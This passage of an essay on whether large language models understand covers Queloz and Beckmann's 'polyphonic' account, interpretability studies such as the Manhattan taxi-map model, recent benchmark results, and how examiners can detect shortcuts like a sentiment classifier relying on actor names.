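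Queloz and Beckmann prefer "polyphonic", a term for music with several independent voices. They object to "fractured" because it suggests that something once whole has broken, when having many voices can make a model more accurate, as when it adds 36 and 59, or keep it working when one part fails. They compare a model to a jury whose members change every day. Each new panel reads the earlier panels' notes and adds its own, some expert and some mistaken, and the last panel has to deliver a verdict even though no juror has grasped the whole case.

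On their definition, a model understands what it is doing in a given case when four conditions hold. The model must contain sound circuitry for the task, meaning mechanisms that reflect how the subject works well enough to give reliable answers. The case must activate this circuitry, the model must apply it correctly, and the circuitry must control the output. Several crude methods can together count as sound circuitry, and different circuits may perform the task on different occasions. So neither a shortcut in a model nor a well-studied circuit that is sometimes inactive proves that the model lacks understanding.

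Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on sequences of turns from Manhattan taxi routes. Its turns were nearly always legal, but they sometimes implied impossible streets, and it did much worse when the researchers forced it to make detours. They concluded that it was far from having recovered the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and André Freitas later reported that they had recovered an accurate map from the model's internal activity. They attributed the errors to the mechanism that tracks the taxi's position, which became unreliable on long or unusual journeys, rather than to a faulty map.

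That distinction matters to an engineer, because a missing map and a lost position need different repairs, but it may matter less to a passenger. Talk of hidden understanding could also excuse any failure, since one can always suppose that the right circuit was present but overridden by others. Queloz and Beckmann's definition guards against this only when someone has found the circuit, as in the taxi model and the arguments about apples. Nobody has reported finding such a circuit for GPT-4o's rhymes.

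Whether "polyphonic" or "fractured" is the better word depends partly on what we want from understanding. "Polyphonic" seems fair if we are deciding whether to trust Claude's sums, because a combination of rough methods that reliably gives the right total is as good as a single neat one. But objectual understanding, on most accounts, consists in grasping how things are connected. If a model can state a rule, apply it and spot errors in applying it, but these abilities are unconnected, it lacks connections that a person who understands the subject would have, and "fractured" is the better description. Beckmann and Queloz were less forgiving in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, where they wrote that the mixture of good and bad mechanisms prevents LLMs from earning the trust we give to more unified minds.

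### Old models and new scores

The networks for Othello and modular addition were small models built for experiments, and GPT-2 is seven years old. Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B all date from 2024. Models have improved greatly since then. When the research organisation Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, the news outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems, and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated, meaning it was too easy to distinguish the best models.

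Some conclusions about what models can't do are already out of date. Beckmann and Queloz distinguished crystallised understanding, which a model acquires in training, from fluid understanding, which it would need to discover a new rule while answering. They thought LLMs were weak at fluid understanding and cited ARC-AGI, a test in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. By July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, had verified a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 on the first version of the test.

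In September 2026, the foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the much harder third version with standard software around the model, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context. The weights were the same both times, so a claim about what Astra understands has to specify whether it is about the trained model alone or the model combined with the software around it.

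Research on how models work internally has moved more slowly. Constantin Venhoff and colleagues (2026) compared a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of steps before it answers, with the base model it came from. They found that the base model already had the patterns of activity for steps such as planning, checking and backtracking. Training a simple program to choose the next step and nudge the base model towards it closed most of the performance gap between the two models. Some recent gains may therefore come from better coordination of abilities that models already had.

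Queloz and Beckmann argue that the older studies remain relevant because they show what is possible. If a small transformer can learn a general rule, a larger one should be able to as well, and several lines of research suggest that larger models generalise better. This gives us reason to expect sound circuitry in GPT-6 Astra, but it doesn't show where the model has any. A larger model also has more room for memorised answers and shortcuts alongside its rules. Developers have begun to include some evidence about features and circuits in their reports on new models, though nobody can yet reverse-engineer a whole model of this size.

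High scores on new research-level problems show that a model isn't just looking up the answers, which would be impossible for the same reason that nobody could build Block's machine. But the scores don't show whether the model's method is unified or a patchwork, because Freeborn, like Queloz and Beckmann, expects a disunited system to do very well on many questions too. The scores also don't show how the model will do on other kinds of questions. In one experiment, a version of GPT-2 sorted film reviews into favourable and unfavourable very reliably, but researchers then discovered that it was relying on the names of the actors. When they swapped in the name of an actor who usually appeared in the opposite kind of review, the model's classification often flipped.

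Examiners can expose a shortcut like that without access to the model's weights by varying the details of their questions. For preeclampsia, they could check that the diagnosis stays the same when they describe the same patient in different words, and that it changes when they alter a fact that matters to the disease. With access to the weights, researchers could also repeat the Claude 3.5 Haiku experiment on a 2026 model, using several hundred patients instead of one.
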